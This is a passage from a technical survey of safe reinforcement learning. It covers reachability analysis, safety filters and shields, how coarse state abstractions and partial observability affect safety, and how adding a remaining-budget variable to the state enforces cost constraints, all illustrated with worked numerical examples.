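From distance 2 and speed 3, braking leads to (0, 2) and coasting leads to (−1, 3). In round 1, the better of these has a margin of 0, so the value falls from 2 to 0. By round 2, the value of (0, 2) has fallen to −1 because even braking from there carries the trolley over the line, so the value of (2, 3) also falls to −1. From (3, 3), the trolley can stop exactly on the line.

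Hamilton–Jacobi reachability is the continuous-time version. If V(x, t) is the best achievable minimum margin over the next t seconds and f(x, u) is the rate of change of the state x under control u, the equation becomes

min( −∂V/∂t + max over u of ∇V · f(x, u), l(x) − V ) = 0, with V(x, 0) = l(x).

The gradient ∇V points in the direction in which V rises fastest, so it also gives the best evasive action. Solvers usually store V on a grid of states. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (Wang, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) does this for a small car on a race track, using two state variables for position and one each for heading, speed and turning rate. In its plots, the region of safe positions shrinks inwards from the edges of the track as speed rises.

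A grid's size grows exponentially with the number of variables. With 100 points per variable, five variables need ten billion points and six need a trillion. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* (Ganai, Gao and Herbert, 2024) reports that practical uses of the grid method have had at most six dimensions. This limit is a strong reason to drop variables, or to train a neural network to approximate V instead. The paper lists learned versions that handle up to 112 dimensions.

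Learning runs into a problem with the equation itself, which has false solutions. In the trolley example, if no margin is below −100, the function that equals −100 everywhere satisfies the equation, and it would mark every state as lost. Fisac, Lugovoy and colleagues (2019), in *Bridging Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Analysis and Reinforcement Learning*, therefore introduced a discount factor γ below 1:

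V(s) = (1 − γ) l(s) + γ min( l(s), max over a of V(s′) ).

*λ-Reachability* (2026) explains that the discounted version has only one solution, which approaches the true V as γ approaches 1. For smaller γ the solution is too optimistic, because part of each value is the current margin. The doomed state (2, 3) has a true value of −1. With γ = 0.9 its computed value is −0.61, so it is still classified as lost, but with γ = 0.5 the value is +0.75, so it is wrongly classified as viable. The method in *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control* (2026) does not need the discount, because it works over a bounded time horizon.

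### Leaving out the speed

Suppose a car that can brake at 5 metres per second squared is 30 metres from an obstacle. From speed v it needs v²/(2 × 5) metres to stop, so it can avoid the obstacle if its speed is at most √(2 × 5 × 30) ≈ 17.3 metres per second.

Suppose the state records the car's position but not its speed, which can be anything up to 20 metres per second. The cell for "30 metres away" then contains both cars that can stop in time and cars that can't. A car braking at 5 metres per second squared from top speed needs 20²/(2 × 5) = 40 metres to stop, so a filter that rules out crashes has to treat every position within 40 metres as unsafe. A car moving at 1 metre per second needs only 10 centimetres to stop, but the filter treats it as unsafe at 30 metres too.

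Recording an approximate speed recovers part of the difference. The table shows how much room a filter must require for a car whose true speed is 11 metres per second.

| What the state records about speed | Fastest car in the cell | Room required |
|---|---|---|
| Exact speed | 11 m/s | 12.1 m |
| Bands of 2 m/s | 12 m/s | 14.4 m |
| Bands of 5 m/s | 15 m/s | 22.5 m |
| Nothing | 20 m/s | 40 m |

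A filter that assumed an average speed of 10 metres per second would require only 10 metres, and faster cars would then hit the obstacle.

Noisy measurements also make more situations look unsafe. In *Estimation-Aware Reachability*, Paudel and Borquez (2026) simulate a vehicle that evades a pursuer whose position it can only estimate. They add the uncertainty of the estimate to the state and let an adversary choose the measurement errors within a bound. At the lowest uncertainty they report, the unsafe region has on average 13.6 times the area it has when the pursuer's position is known perfectly. At the highest, it has 37 times the area. These ratios are large partly because they chose a very noisy sensor and assumed worst-case errors.

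Ignoring the uncertainty led to far more collisions. Of the runs that began with low uncertainty, 31.4% ended in a collision without a filter, and 30.4% did with a filter that treated the estimate as the truth. A filter that accounted for uncertainty cut this to 2.5%, but it intervened in every run.

Recording how uncertain the estimate is at each moment also helps. In another simulation, a car steered past an obstacle using a beacon whose signal became noisier with distance. A filter with a fixed margin, wide enough for the greatest uncertainty, prevented every collision in 2,000 runs but was active 49% of the time. A filter that tracked the uncertainty also prevented every collision and was active only 29% of the time.

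### Shields and what their abstraction must include

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) describes a filter, called a *shield*, that is built before learning starts from a safety rule and a finite abstraction of the environment. The abstraction specifies which observations can follow which actions. The method treats the problem as a game in which the environment picks the next observation and the agent picks the next action, and uses elimination to find the game states from which the agent can always obey the rule. The shield allows only actions that keep the game in those states. It works with any learning algorithm because it needs only the observations and actions.

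One example is a water tank that holds 100 litres and must neither overflow nor run dry. Water flows out at up to 1 litre per second, and flows in at 1 to 2 litres per second while a valve is open. After each switch, the valve must keep its setting for at least three seconds. The resulting game has 602 states. The shield stops the agent from opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres, because the valve would have to stay open for three seconds, which could add 6 litres if no water flowed out.

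The abstraction must *over-approximate* the environment, that is, include everything the environment can do. If the designer wrongly assumed that at most 1 litre per second flows in, the shield would let the agent open the valve at 96 litres, and the tank could reach 102. Overestimating the inflow is safe but restricts the agent more than necessary. If the abstraction allowed 10 litres per second, the shield would forbid opening the valve above 69 litres.

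The shield also stops protecting the agent if the environment does something that the abstraction rules out. The game then moves to a state defined as won by the agent, where the shield allows every action. Alshiekh and colleagues designed it this way because they guarantee safety only in environments that match the abstraction.

The shield provably interferes as little as possible, but only relative to the abstraction. It forbids an action only if that action could lead to a violation in some environment consistent with the abstraction. The action may still be harmless in the real environment.

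A coarse abstraction can still be enough to keep an agent safe if the agent has plenty of room. In one experiment, a simulated car drives around a block, moving 3 pixels per step and turning by at most 7.5 degrees. The shield receives only which side of the car is within 60 pixels of a wall. The car can make a right-angle turn in 12 steps, covering at most 36 pixels, so 60 pixels is enough room to turn away. The shielded car never crashed, while an unshielded one was still crashing at the end of training.

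### Transitions that no real state makes

Shields for continuous systems usually divide the state space into a grid. The abstraction includes a transition from cell C to cell C′ if at least one state in C can reach C′ in one step. A cell is safe if some action leads only to safe cells.

A coarser state can create paths that no ground state follows. A car travelling at up to 20 metres per second can stop within 40 metres because its speed falls as it brakes, but a grid over position alone cannot represent the falling speed. In every cell, the abstraction again allows any speed up to 20 metres per second, so a braking car might always reach the next cell. Elimination marks the cell nearest the obstacle as unsafe, then the one behind it, and so on, until no position is safe at any distance.

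*Efficient Shield Synthesis via State-Space Transformation* (Brorholt, Høeg-Petersen and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which no variable is missing. A point circles the centre of a plane, where there is a round obstacle. Any point that starts outside the obstacle stays outside, because its distance from the centre never changes. But on a square grid of 16 cells, every cell contains some state that moves into a cell already marked as unsafe, so elimination removes all 16 cells.

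One remedy is a finer grid, but the computation it requires grows quickly. Brorholt and colleagues instead convert the state to polar coordinates, an angle and a radius, before dividing the space into cells. The obstacle's edge is then a straight line of constant radius, and each trajectory runs parallel to it, so elimination marks only the cells that touch the obstacle as unsafe.

The experiments test the idea on three systems. The first is a satellite that can move inwards or outwards as it circles the centre and must avoid several obstacles. The second is a ball that must keep bouncing. It loses energy each time it lands, and the agent can hit it only when it is at least 4 metres up. The third is a cart-pole, a cart that must keep a pole upright.

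| System | Usual coordinates | Cells and time | New coordinates | Cells and time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite | Horizontal and vertical position | 176,400; 2 min 41 s | Angle and radius | 27,300; 10 s |
| Bouncing ball | Velocity and height | 520,000; 19 min | Mechanical energy and velocity | 650; 1.3 s |
| Cart-pole | Angle and angular velocity | 900; 0.5 s | Angle, and angular velocity minus a fitted curve | 400; 0.2 s |

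Energy is a good coordinate for the ball because it stays constant in flight. A 1-kilogram ball needs 9.81 × 4 ≈ 39 joules to rise to 4 metres. If the ball has less energy than that, the agent can never hit it again and it will eventually come to rest. Much of the boundary of the viable set is therefore a straight line in terms of energy, but a curve in terms of velocity and height.

The new coordinates must still separate the states that matter. Energy and velocity together determine the ball's height, so no information is lost. Energy and height determine the ball's speed but not whether it is rising or falling, and with those two coordinates the method marked every cell as unsafe.

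For the cart-pole, Brorholt and colleagues knew of no helpful constant quantity. Every cell of a 20 × 20 grid over the usual coordinates came out unsafe, so they stopped elimination after three rounds, fitted a curve through the middle of the remaining region, and measured angular velocity relative to that curve. A grid over the new coordinates, also with 400 cells, produced a working shield.

Better coordinates improved the learned policies too. The satellite agent earns reward by visiting target areas. When it learned on the usual coordinates, its return was 1.499 with the polar shield, 1.123 with no shield and 0.786 with the shield on the usual grid. That grid blocks a large area around the central obstacle where carrying straight on is safe. Brorholt and colleagues chose the grid sizes by eye to make the shields look similar, so the comparisons of size and time are approximate.

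### Filters that cost no reward

Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, show when a filter costs nothing in the long run. They define a *perfect* filter as one that leaves every viability-preserving action unchanged and replaces every other action with a viability-preserving one. Their theorem says that an agent that learns behind a perfect filter has three guarantees:

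- It never leaves the viable set, even during training.
- Any learning algorithm that converges on ordinary MDPs also converges here, provided its usual conditions, such as enough exploration, still hold behind the filter.
- A policy that is within ε of the best possible return behind the filter is, when run with the same filter, within ε of the best safe policy.

The theorem assumes that every episode starts in the viable set, that rewards are bounded, and that transitions, rewards and the filter do not change over time. It also assumes that a perfect filter exists, which is the hardest condition to meet in practice.

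In each state, a perfect filter outputs exactly the viability-preserving actions. An agent that can propose any action therefore has the same options after filtering as an agent that chooses only among safe actions, so the best achievable return is the same. But because the filter corrects unsafe proposals without penalty, the agent may learn to make them, so the filter must stay on after training.

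Oh and colleagues tested this on two tasks from Safety Gymnasium, a set of simulated environments for safe reinforcement learning. In Goal, a wheeled robot drives to a target without touching pillars or walls. In Circle, it earns reward for driving fast along a circle inside a walled square. The robot's observations have 72 dimensions in Goal and 40 in Circle, far too many for a grid, so they trained a neural network to approximate the safety value function, along with a fallback policy.

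One filter checked the learned value function directly. The other simulated each proposed action followed by up to 100 steps of the fallback policy and allowed the action only if the robot could come to a stop. Oh and colleagues compared both filters with SAC, a standard algorithm, and CPO, an algorithm for constrained MDPs. In the SAC runs, each violation ended the episode.

Over five training runs per task, the simulation-based filter had no violations. The value-based filter had some because its network was imperfect, but fewer than either baseline. On Goal, both filters matched SAC's final return. On Circle, the simulation-based filter learned faster than SAC and got a higher return, probably because the reward for speed near a wall leads an unfiltered agent into many crashes. CPO did much worse with the same amount of training, although on Goal it caught up when trained longer.

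These results support the guarantee of safety during training more directly than the claim of optimality, because neither filter was perfect in the theorem's sense and the best possible safe return on these tasks is unknown. But they show that an approximate filter can be permissive enough not to visibly reduce reward.

### What a wrongly forbidden action costs

A filter that sees only φ(s) is safe from every viable state only if each action it allows in a cell preserves viability from all the viable states in that cell. It is therefore perfect only if the viable states in each cell have the same viability-preserving actions, whereas the merging test requires only that they share at least one.

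The proof by Oh and colleagues also shows that an agent with a safe but imperfect filter still has a well-defined problem, but with fewer actions. Its best possible return is that of the best policy the filter allows, even if the agent itself sees the full state. A coarse representation in the filter therefore lowers this return only if the filter wrongly forbids safe actions that the best safe policy needs.

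For example, suppose the car is standing still 30 metres from the obstacle and has to make a delivery 10 metres from the obstacle. It can accelerate and brake at 5 metres per second squared. The fastest safe trip takes 4 seconds. The car accelerates for 10 metres, reaches 10 metres per second, and brakes for the last 10 metres.

With speed recorded in bands of 5 metres per second, the filter wrongly forbids many safe actions but doesn't affect this trip. Below 10 metres per second it requires at most 10 metres of room, which the car always has. If it intervenes when the car reaches 10 metres per second, it makes the car brake, which the car was about to do anyway. With no record of speed, every position within 40 metres counts as unsafe. The filter allows only braking there, so the car never moves and never makes the delivery.

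The theorem assumes that failure must have probability zero, which lets a filter judge each state separately. This doesn't work if some risk is acceptable.

Junges, Jansen and colleagues (2015), in *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning for MDPs*, give an example in which the chance of reaching a bad state must be at most 0.3. The agent chooses a or b in one state and c or d in another. Choosing both a and c leads to the bad state with probability 0.36, and every other combination is acceptable. A filter that judges each state separately must forbid either a or c, and either choice rules out a safe policy. The number of such conflicts can grow exponentially with the number of states. Junges and colleagues therefore compute one safe set of allowed actions at a time, learn the best policy within it, and look for another set that excludes that policy.

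## When does a safe policy need to remember what it has observed?

The filters in the last section use only the current description of a situation. An agent with a camera or a noisy position sensor can often do better by also using earlier observations, just as the agent in the two corridors could choose the correct turn by remembering a colour.

The standard model for this is the *partially observable Markov decision process* (POMDP), an MDP in which the agent receives an observation after each step instead of the ground state. The policy may depend on the whole history of observations and actions, but histories grow without limit, so in practice the agent needs a summary of them. We want to know how much of the history this summary has to keep for the policy to be safe.

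### Keeping track of where the agent could be

The most complete summary is the *belief* b, which gives the probability b(s) of being in each ground state s, given the history. After action a and observation z, Bayes' rule gives the new belief:

b′(s′) = O(z | s′) · Σₛ b(s) P(s′ | s, a) / N

Here O(z | s′) is the probability of observing z in state s′, and N is the number that makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

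The *belief support* is the set of states the agent could be in, meaning those with b(s) > 0. We can update it without any probabilities. The new support contains every state that the action could reach from some state in the old support and that could produce the observation.

*Enforcing Almost-Sure Reachability in POMDPs* (Junges, Jansen and Seshia, 2020) illustrates this with a small maze. Its top row has five squares, numbered 1 to 5 from left to right. Passages lead south from squares 1, 3 and 5. Their upper squares are 6, 7 and 8, and their lower squares are 9, 10 and 11. There is cheese in square 10, and the agent must avoid squares 9 and 11. It sees only which neighbouring squares are open, so 6, 7 and 8 look the same.

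Suppose the agent starts in square 7 with probability 98%, and in squares 6 and 8 with probability 1% each. Going south would reach the cheese 98% of the time and a forbidden square 2% of the time. Going north is safe. The table shows what happens if the agent starts in square 6.

| Action | Openings the agent then sees | Belief support |
|---|---|---|
| (start) | North, south | {6, 7, 8} |
| North | East, south | {1} |
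| East | East, west | {2} |
| East | East, south, west | {3} |
| South | North, south | {7} |
| South | (cheese) | {10} |

The first move could lead to squares 1, 3 or 5, and the new observation rules out 3 and 5. The agent sees the same openings in the first and fifth rows, but south is dangerous in the first and safe in the fifth, so no policy that uses only the current observation can reach the cheese safely from this start. Adding one bit that records whether the agent has been in the top row is enough.

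If the agent only had to avoid squares 9 and 11, it wouldn't need the bit of memory. It could avoid them by going north in every passage, although it would never reach the cheese. So whether a policy needs memory depends on the exact requirement as well as on the sensor.

The 98% did not affect which moves were allowed. The probability of failure is the sum, over the states in the support, of b(s) times the probability of failing from s. Since no term is negative, the sum is zero only if every term is zero. A state with a belief of one in a million can therefore rule out an action just as a state with a belief of 98% can. Junges and colleagues use the general result that if one belief allows a policy that surely avoids failure and almost surely reaches a target, so does every belief with the same support.

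We can therefore find the safe policies by running the elimination algorithm on belief supports instead of ground states. The algorithm first discards every support that contains a failure state. In the two-junction example, {A} and {B} remain, but {A, B} is eliminated because neither turn is safe at both junctions.

Belief supports are not enough for every requirement. Whether a policy meets a bound on expected cost depends on the probabilities, as it did at the two junctions. Relying on supports can also lead to wrong conclusions about long-run behaviour. *Revelations* (Belly, Fijalkow and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with two states and a signal that never changes. The support soon contains both states and stays that way, and one natural way of analysing supports then leads to the wrong conclusion that the agent can eventually stop visiting the second state.

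### A safe policy can need exponential memory

A POMDP with n states has up to 2ⁿ − 1 belief supports, so a policy that remembers its current support may need exponentially many memory values. In *Qualitative Analysis of Partially-observable Markov Decision Processes*, Chatterjee, Doyen and Henzinger (2009) proved that some POMDPs require exponential memory even if the policy can randomise.

Their construction has a visible start state and n hidden loops, whose lengths are the first n prime numbers. From the start, the agent moves to the first state of a random loop. All loop states look the same, so it doesn't know which loop it is in. It can choose one of n numbered actions or a reset, with these effects:

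- A numbered action moves the agent one state along its loop with probability 1/2, and otherwise sends it back to the start.
- The exception is the last state of each loop, where the action with that loop's number leads to failure.
- A reset is safe only in the last state of a loop, from which it returns the agent to the start. Anywhere else it leads to failure.

The agent can count its steps since leaving the start. On step j, it is in the last state of a loop exactly when the loop's length divides j. For two loops of lengths 2 and 3, the safe actions are as follows.

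| Step | Loops in which this is the last state | Safe actions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 1 and 2 |
| 2 | Length 2 | 2 |
| 3 | Length 3 | 1 |
| 4 | Length 2 | 2 |
| 5 | None | 1 and 2 |
| 6 | Both | Reset |

On step 6, each numbered action fails in one of the loops, so the agent must reset. On every earlier step, a reset fails in at least one loop. The agent must therefore count to 6, the product of the loop lengths. With ten loops, the POMDP has only 131 states, but the agent must count to 6,469,693,230.

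A policy with fewer memory values than this product must fail. To be safe, it has to be able to reset on the last step of the count. But it sees the same observation on every step, so some memory value must occur twice on the way there. Cutting out the steps between the two occurrences gives a shorter run that also has positive probability and in which the policy resets too early. This argument also applies to randomised policies because it covers every run they make possible. Since the agent keeps returning to the start and has some chance of failing on every trip, it eventually fails with probability 1.

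This is a worst case, and it is less demanding in practice than it sounds. A counter up to 6.5 billion takes only 33 bits. Long trips are also very rare, because each numbered action has a 50% chance of ending the trip. If the agent could count correctly only up to 50, about one trip in 10¹⁵ would exceed that limit. The agent needs the larger counter only because the probability of failure must be exactly zero.

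### Finding a safe policy

Complexity theory describes how the time needed to solve a problem grows with its size. Any algorithm for an EXPTIME-complete problem takes exponential time in the worst case. For an NP-complete problem such as 3-SAT, one can at least check a proposed solution quickly. The table shows how hard it is to decide whether a suitable policy exists.

| Requirement, with probability 1 | Policy may use the whole history | Policy may use only the current observation |
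|---|---|---|
| Avoid failure | EXPTIME-complete | NP-complete |
| Reach a target | EXPTIME-complete | NP-complete |
| Reach a target and avoid failure | EXPTIME-complete | NP-complete |

The middle column lists results reported by Chatterjee and colleagues and by Junges and colleagues. The first entry in the last column follows from the 3-SAT puzzle in the section on merging.

The amount of memory a policy needs also depends on the requirement. A memoryless policy that picks actions at random is enough to give the agent some chance of reaching a target, but giving it some chance of avoiding failure forever can take exponential memory.

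Chatterjee, Chmelík and Davies (2015), in *A Symbolic SAT-based Algorithm for Almost-sure Reachability with Small Strategies in POMDPs*, prove the NP-completeness result for reaching a target and show that it also holds for policies with a small, fixed amount of memory. They turn the search for such a policy into a logical formula and use a SAT solver to look for truth values that satisfy it.

In one set of tests, a robot has to cross a hallway with traps while sensing only the walls next to it. Two memory values were enough for every size solved, but one was not. The solver found a policy for a version with 39,273 states in 19 minutes, while a method that builds all the belief supports solved only the smallest version, with 3,573 states, within the 30-minute limit. In another set, a robot needed five memory values to evade a pursuer that it sees only at close range. These counts include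 any memory of the current observation, because the robot's action depends on the memory value alone.

These tests suggest that realistic tasks often need little memory. But if a search over policies with small memories finds no safe one, a safe policy with more memory may still exist.

### Almost certain safety implies certain safety

Belly and colleagues show that if policies in a finite POMDP can avoid failure with probability arbitrarily close to 1, then some policy avoids it with probability exactly 1. So if no policy avoids failure with probability 1, the probability of failure can't be made arbitrarily close to zero.

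If every policy has some chance of failure, an adversary who picked the outcome of each random transition could force a failure without passing through any belief support twice, and so within 2ⁿ − 1 steps. If β is the smallest non-zero probability in the model, these outcomes occur by chance with probability at least β raised to the power 2ⁿ − 1, so every policy fails with at least that probability.

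With ten states and β = 0.1, the floor is 10⁻¹⁰²³, so a policy could be safe in practice even though no perfectly safe policy exists.

The result does not hold for reaching a target. In the classic tiger problem, a tiger is behind one of two doors, and the agent can listen for hints that are usually right but sometimes wrong. If it listens long enough and then opens the door the hints favour, it can reach the safe room with probability arbitrarily close to 1, but not with certainty, because any finite run of hints might be misleading. It can avoid the tiger with certainty, though, by listening forever.

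Belly and colleagues study a version in which each act of listening also has a 5% chance of giving a definite answer. The agent can keep listening until it gets one, which takes 20 attempts on average, and then reach the safe room with probability 1. The uncertain hints never shrink its belief support, but a definite answer reduces it to a single state.

For safety, some policy succeeds with probability 1 exactly when policies can get arbitrarily close to 1, so the elimination algorithm settles both questions. For reaching a target, the first question is EXPTIME-complete and the second is undecidable.

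### How a noisy sensor limits success

If the agent can't listen forever, its sensor limits how often it can succeed. Information theory makes this precise for a single decision. Let S be the situation the agent needs to know, such as which junction it is at, and let O be everything its sensor has reported. The *mutual information* I(S; O) measures in bits how much O reveals about S. Let p₀ be the best success rate without a sensor. Any success rate p above p₀ must then satisfy

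p log₂(p / p₀) + (1 − p) log₂((1 − p) / (1 − p₀)) ≤ I(S; O).

This is a form of Fano's inequality. To see why it holds, imagine a second world in which the sensor's reports are drawn at random, independently of the true situation. The same policy succeeds there at most a fraction p₀ of the time. The left side measures how well the agent's successes and failures distinguish the two worlds. The mutual information measures how well the situation and the reports together distinguish them, and the successes and failures can't do better than that.

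Suppose the agent reaches junctions A and B equally often, and its memory of the corridor's colour is right 90% of the time. Without the memory, p₀ is 0.5. The memory carries about 0.53 bits, so the inequality limits the success rate to 90%, which the agent achieves by acting on its memory. Guaranteed success would require a full bit. A majority vote over three independent reports, each also 90% accurate, would raise the success rate to 97.2%, but no finite number of such reports could raise it to 100%.

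The bound can also be loose. If the agent reaches A in 99% of episodes, the same memory carries only 0.025 bits, yet the inequality no longer rules out perfect success. The agent can succeed in at most 99% of episodes, by always turning right, because A is still about 11 times as likely as B even when the memory indicates B.

### Shields that track the belief support

A shield on fully observed states checks each action against the current state, but under partial observability it has to check against every state in the belief support. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (Carr, Junges and colleagues, 2022) tests such shields with deep reinforcement learning and distinguishes them from a *state estimator*, which computes the belief support and gives it to the agent as extra input. The shield uses the belief support to block actions after which the agent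 might be unable to avoid failure or reach its target.

Both require a partial model of the environment, including its states, where the agent could start and what it observes in each state. The agent doesn't need to know rewards or exact probabilities. What it must know about the transitions depends on the guarantee:

- For avoiding failure, the model must over-approximate the real transitions, as in the water tank example. (The sentence that introduces this theorem in the paper states the condition the wrong way round, but the theorem itself is correct.)
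- For also reaching a target, the model must contain exactly the real transitions. If it included a door that is in fact always locked, the shield might let the agent into a room whose only exit is that door.

The shield can't force the agent to make progress, so the agent is guaranteed to reach the target only if it also keeps trying every allowed action. A policy that randomises over all allowed actions does this.

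The experiments use six grid worlds, and computing a shield took under three minutes in each.

| Environment | Task | States | Time to compute shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle | Leave a maze of traps from an uncertain start | 37 | 2 s |
| Refuel | Cross a grid without hitting an obstacle or running out of energy | 270 | 6 s |
| Rocks | Collect a valuable rock and deliver it | 331 | 19 s |
| Evade | Reach a door while escaping a faster robot | 4,232 | 142 s |
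| Intercept | Meet a robot before it leaves the grid | 4,705 | 116 s |
| Avoid | Reach a corner without being caught by patrols | 5,976 | 167 s |

Carr and colleagues trained agents for 5,000 episodes with REINFORCE, which updates its policy after whole episodes. The table gives the average number of violations across the six environments. An episode can have at most one violation.

| Shield | Violations during learning | Violations after learning |
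|---|---|---|
| None | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| On throughout | 0 | 0 |
| Switched off suddenly | 1,867 | 502 |
| Switched off gradually | 27 | 5 |

In the gradual version, the shield acts with a probability that falls from 1 to 0, so the agent starts receiving penalties for unsafe actions while the shield still blocks most such actions. The agent learned to imitate the shield well but not perfectly, so a system that can't tolerate any failures would have to keep the shield on.

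State estimation alone did not make exploration safe. The estimator summarises the past, but an unshielded agent still has to enter a trap to learn that it is one. In Obstacle, an unshielded DQN agent estimated the highest value for going south (784, against 733 for the next best action), even though there could be a trap in that direction. It went south twice and hit an obstacle.

In Obstacle, one agent received the observation, the belief support and the list of actions the shield would allow, but it was not forced to choose from that list. A safe policy was clearly expressible on this input, since the agent only had to pick listed actions. It still performed worse than a shielded agent that saw only the raw observation.

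The shield also sped up learning, mainly because shielded episodes lasted long enough to reach the reward. In Obstacle, a random policy crashed after about 12 steps without a shield and reached the goal after about 47 steps with one. A shielded agent needed roughly 2,000 episodes to learn this task without belief supports, but learned it quickly with them. When Carr and colleagues let the agents see the full state, REINFORCE learned the best policy quickly in every environment even without a shield, so the tasks were hard because of partial observability.

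The benefits of shielding varied. In Evade, a random policy reached the door only 8% of the time with a shield and 1% without one. The shield barely improved learning there because the unsafe actions rarely led to a collision. DQN struggled to find the best policy even with a shield. In Refuel, a shield made performance worse when episodes were very short, because it sent the agent back to recharge while the unshielded agent took the risk of trying to reach the goal in time.

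### Building the shield in parts

The number of belief supports grows so quickly that computing one shield for a large environment becomes impossible. *Compositional Shield Synthesis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Partial Observability* (Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu, 2025) splits the environment into parts, such as the four quadrants of a maze, and computes a shield for each. Each part also includes the states just across its border, where the agent is assumed to stop. During a run, each shield checks actions against the possible states within its part, and the agent may take only the actions that all the shields allow.

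They prove that no sequence of allowed actions leads to failure if the parts together cover every state and every possible starting point. But this doesn't guarantee that there is always an allowed action. Suppose a car crosses from one part into the next at 20 metres per second, 10 metres from a wall. The first part's shield doesn't account for the wall and treats reaching the border as safe. By then the car can't avoid a crash, so the second part's shield has no safe action to allow. For tasks with a target, the method therefore computes each part's shield for every state in which the agent could enter from a neighbouring part. A designer would need to confirm that each of these entry states is safe.

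Splitting the environment cut computation time from 598 seconds to 55 for a maze with 101 states, and from 1,861 seconds to 450 for a version of Intercept with 9,690 states. It also produced a shield for a version of Intercept with 49,235 states, where the single-shield method timed out.

The reported state counts show a smaller gain than the abstract, which describes environments "two orders of magnitude larger" than other methods can handle. The largest version of Intercept that the new method solved has about five times as many states as the largest the old method solved, and the largest maze has about 1.6 times as many. The gain on Evade is unknown because its largest version was too big for the old method even to count the states.

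## What must the state record when a safety rule depends on the past?

An agent that sees the full ground state knows where it is, so it doesn't need belief supports. It may still need memory, because some safety rules depend on what happened earlier. If a robot may spend at most ten minutes a day in a hot room, it can't work out from its position alone whether it may stay another minute. The state then has to record something about the past, and how much depends on the exact wording of the rule.

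### A bound on average cost needs no memory

When the only constraint is a single bound on expected total cost, the original state is enough, because for every policy that uses the whole history, some randomised policy that uses only the current state has the same expected reward and cost. This theorem is from Altman's 1999 book on constrained MDPs and is restated in *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (Castellano, Min and colleagues, 2021).

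The reason is that both expectations depend only on how often the agent takes each action in each state. Take any policy with memory, count those frequencies, and build a memoryless policy that picks actions in the same proportions. The new policy visits every state equally often, so both totals stay the same. (If the task lasts a fixed number of steps, the state must include the time.)

In *Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration*, Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022) argue that a record of past cost is often crucial under average bounds too. In their example, a robot can reach its goal by two paths that cross inside a hazardous area. Each path stays within the limit, but starting on one and finishing on the other exceeds it. They conclude that the robot needs to know at the crossing which path it took to get there.

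Altman's theorem shows that the robot doesn't need memory to satisfy a bound on average cost. Suppose it starts on each path half the time and flips a coin at the crossing. Some episodes combine the two high-cost halves and others the two low-cost halves, but the average cost is the same as if the robot had never switched paths. Memory matters in this example if every episode has to stay within the limit.

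### A budget that must hold in every episode

Suppose a delivery robot must first pass a crowded entrance, which has a cost of 1 in half of the episodes and 0 in the rest. It then chooses between a shortcut, with a cost of 1 and a reward of 10, and a detour, with a cost of 0 and a reward of 1. The total cost may be at most 1.

| Rule after the entrance | Average reward | Average cost | Episodes over budget |
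|---|---|---|---|
| Always take the detour | 1 | 0.5 | 0% |
| Always take the shortcut | 10 | 1.5 | 50% |
| Flip a coin | 5.5 | 1 | 25% |
| Take the shortcut only if the entrance cost nothing | 5.5 | 1 | 0% |

If the bound applies only to the average cost, memory doesn't help. Any policy that takes the shortcut in a fraction q of episodes has an average reward of 1 + 9q and an average cost of 0.5 + q. The bound therefore limits q to one half and the average reward to 5.5, whether or not the robot remembers the entrance.

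If the budget must hold with probability one, a robot whose state includes only its position can never take the shortcut, because any chance of doing so puts some episodes over budget. It earns 1, compared with 5.5 for a robot whose state also includes its remaining budget. The coin flip has the same averages as the best rule, but a quarter of its episodes have a cost of 2.

### Adding the remaining budget to the state

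*State augmentation* means adding a variable to the state so that the policy can depend on it. Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Sauté RL*, add the remaining budget, in a form that also handles discounted costs. Their variable z starts at the budget d. After a step with cost l it becomes

z′ = (z − l) / γ,

where γ is the discount factor for costs. Suppose d = 10, γ = 0.9 and the first step has a cost of 4. That leaves 6. A cost at the next step counts for only 0.9 of its size, so those 6 units can pay for 6 / 0.9 ≈ 6.67 units of cost there, and z is 6.67. Dividing by γ lets the same update rule apply at every step, without a clock.

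Costs are never negative, so once z falls below zero it stays there. The discounted total is therefore within budget exactly when z never becomes negative. This turns an almost-sure budget into an ordinary ban on failure, where the failure set contains the augmented states with z < 0. The viable set, elimination and shields all work as before on the pair (s, z).

Sauté RL leaves the learning algorithm alone and changes the environment. A wrapper adds z to the observation and replaces the task's own cost with a large number n whenever z is negative. Sootla and colleagues prove that the best achievable values converge, as n grows, to those of the problem with an infinite penalty. They also prove that if an optimal policy for the infinite penalty has a finite expected cost, it is the best of all policies on (s, z) that keep the budget with probability one. With a finite n, an agent can still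 find it worthwhile to overspend. (A related method adds the weight of the penalty, the Lagrange multiplier, to the state instead.)

### How much budget each action needs

Castellano and colleagues study tasks where each step causes one unit of damage or none, and an episode may contain at most Δ units. Their example has one state and two actions. "Left" brings a reward and a unit of damage, and "right" ends the episode. The best policy goes left Δ times and then right. A policy that depends only on the state must always go right, because if it had any chance of going left, some episodes would exceed Δ units.

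They then compute the smallest budget k(s, a) with which the agent can safely take action a in state s:

k(s, a) = max over possible next states s′ of [ D(s, a, s′) + min over a′ of k(s′, a′) ].

Here D is 1 if the transition can cause damage and 0 otherwise. In the delivery example, the detour needs a budget of 0 and the shortcut needs 1. The entrance needs the larger of 1 + 0 and 0 + 0, which is 1, so the robot can start safely with a budget of 1 but not 0.

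To solve the equation, the algorithm sets every k to zero and repeatedly applies the right-hand side. The starting point matters because adding the same number to every k gives another solution, much as the safety Bellman equation has false solutions. The recursion depends on which transitions are possible but not on their exact probabilities.

A policy on the augmented state is safe exactly when it takes only actions whose k(s, a) is at most the remaining budget. These are the viability-preserving actions of the augmented MDP, and the same table of k works for every budget.

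The table also shows that a policy that always takes the action with the smallest k(s, a) is safe whenever any policy is, even though it does not depend on the remaining budget. So with a single budget, the original state can express a safe policy whenever one exists. The benefit of recording the budget is higher reward, as it was for the delivery robot.

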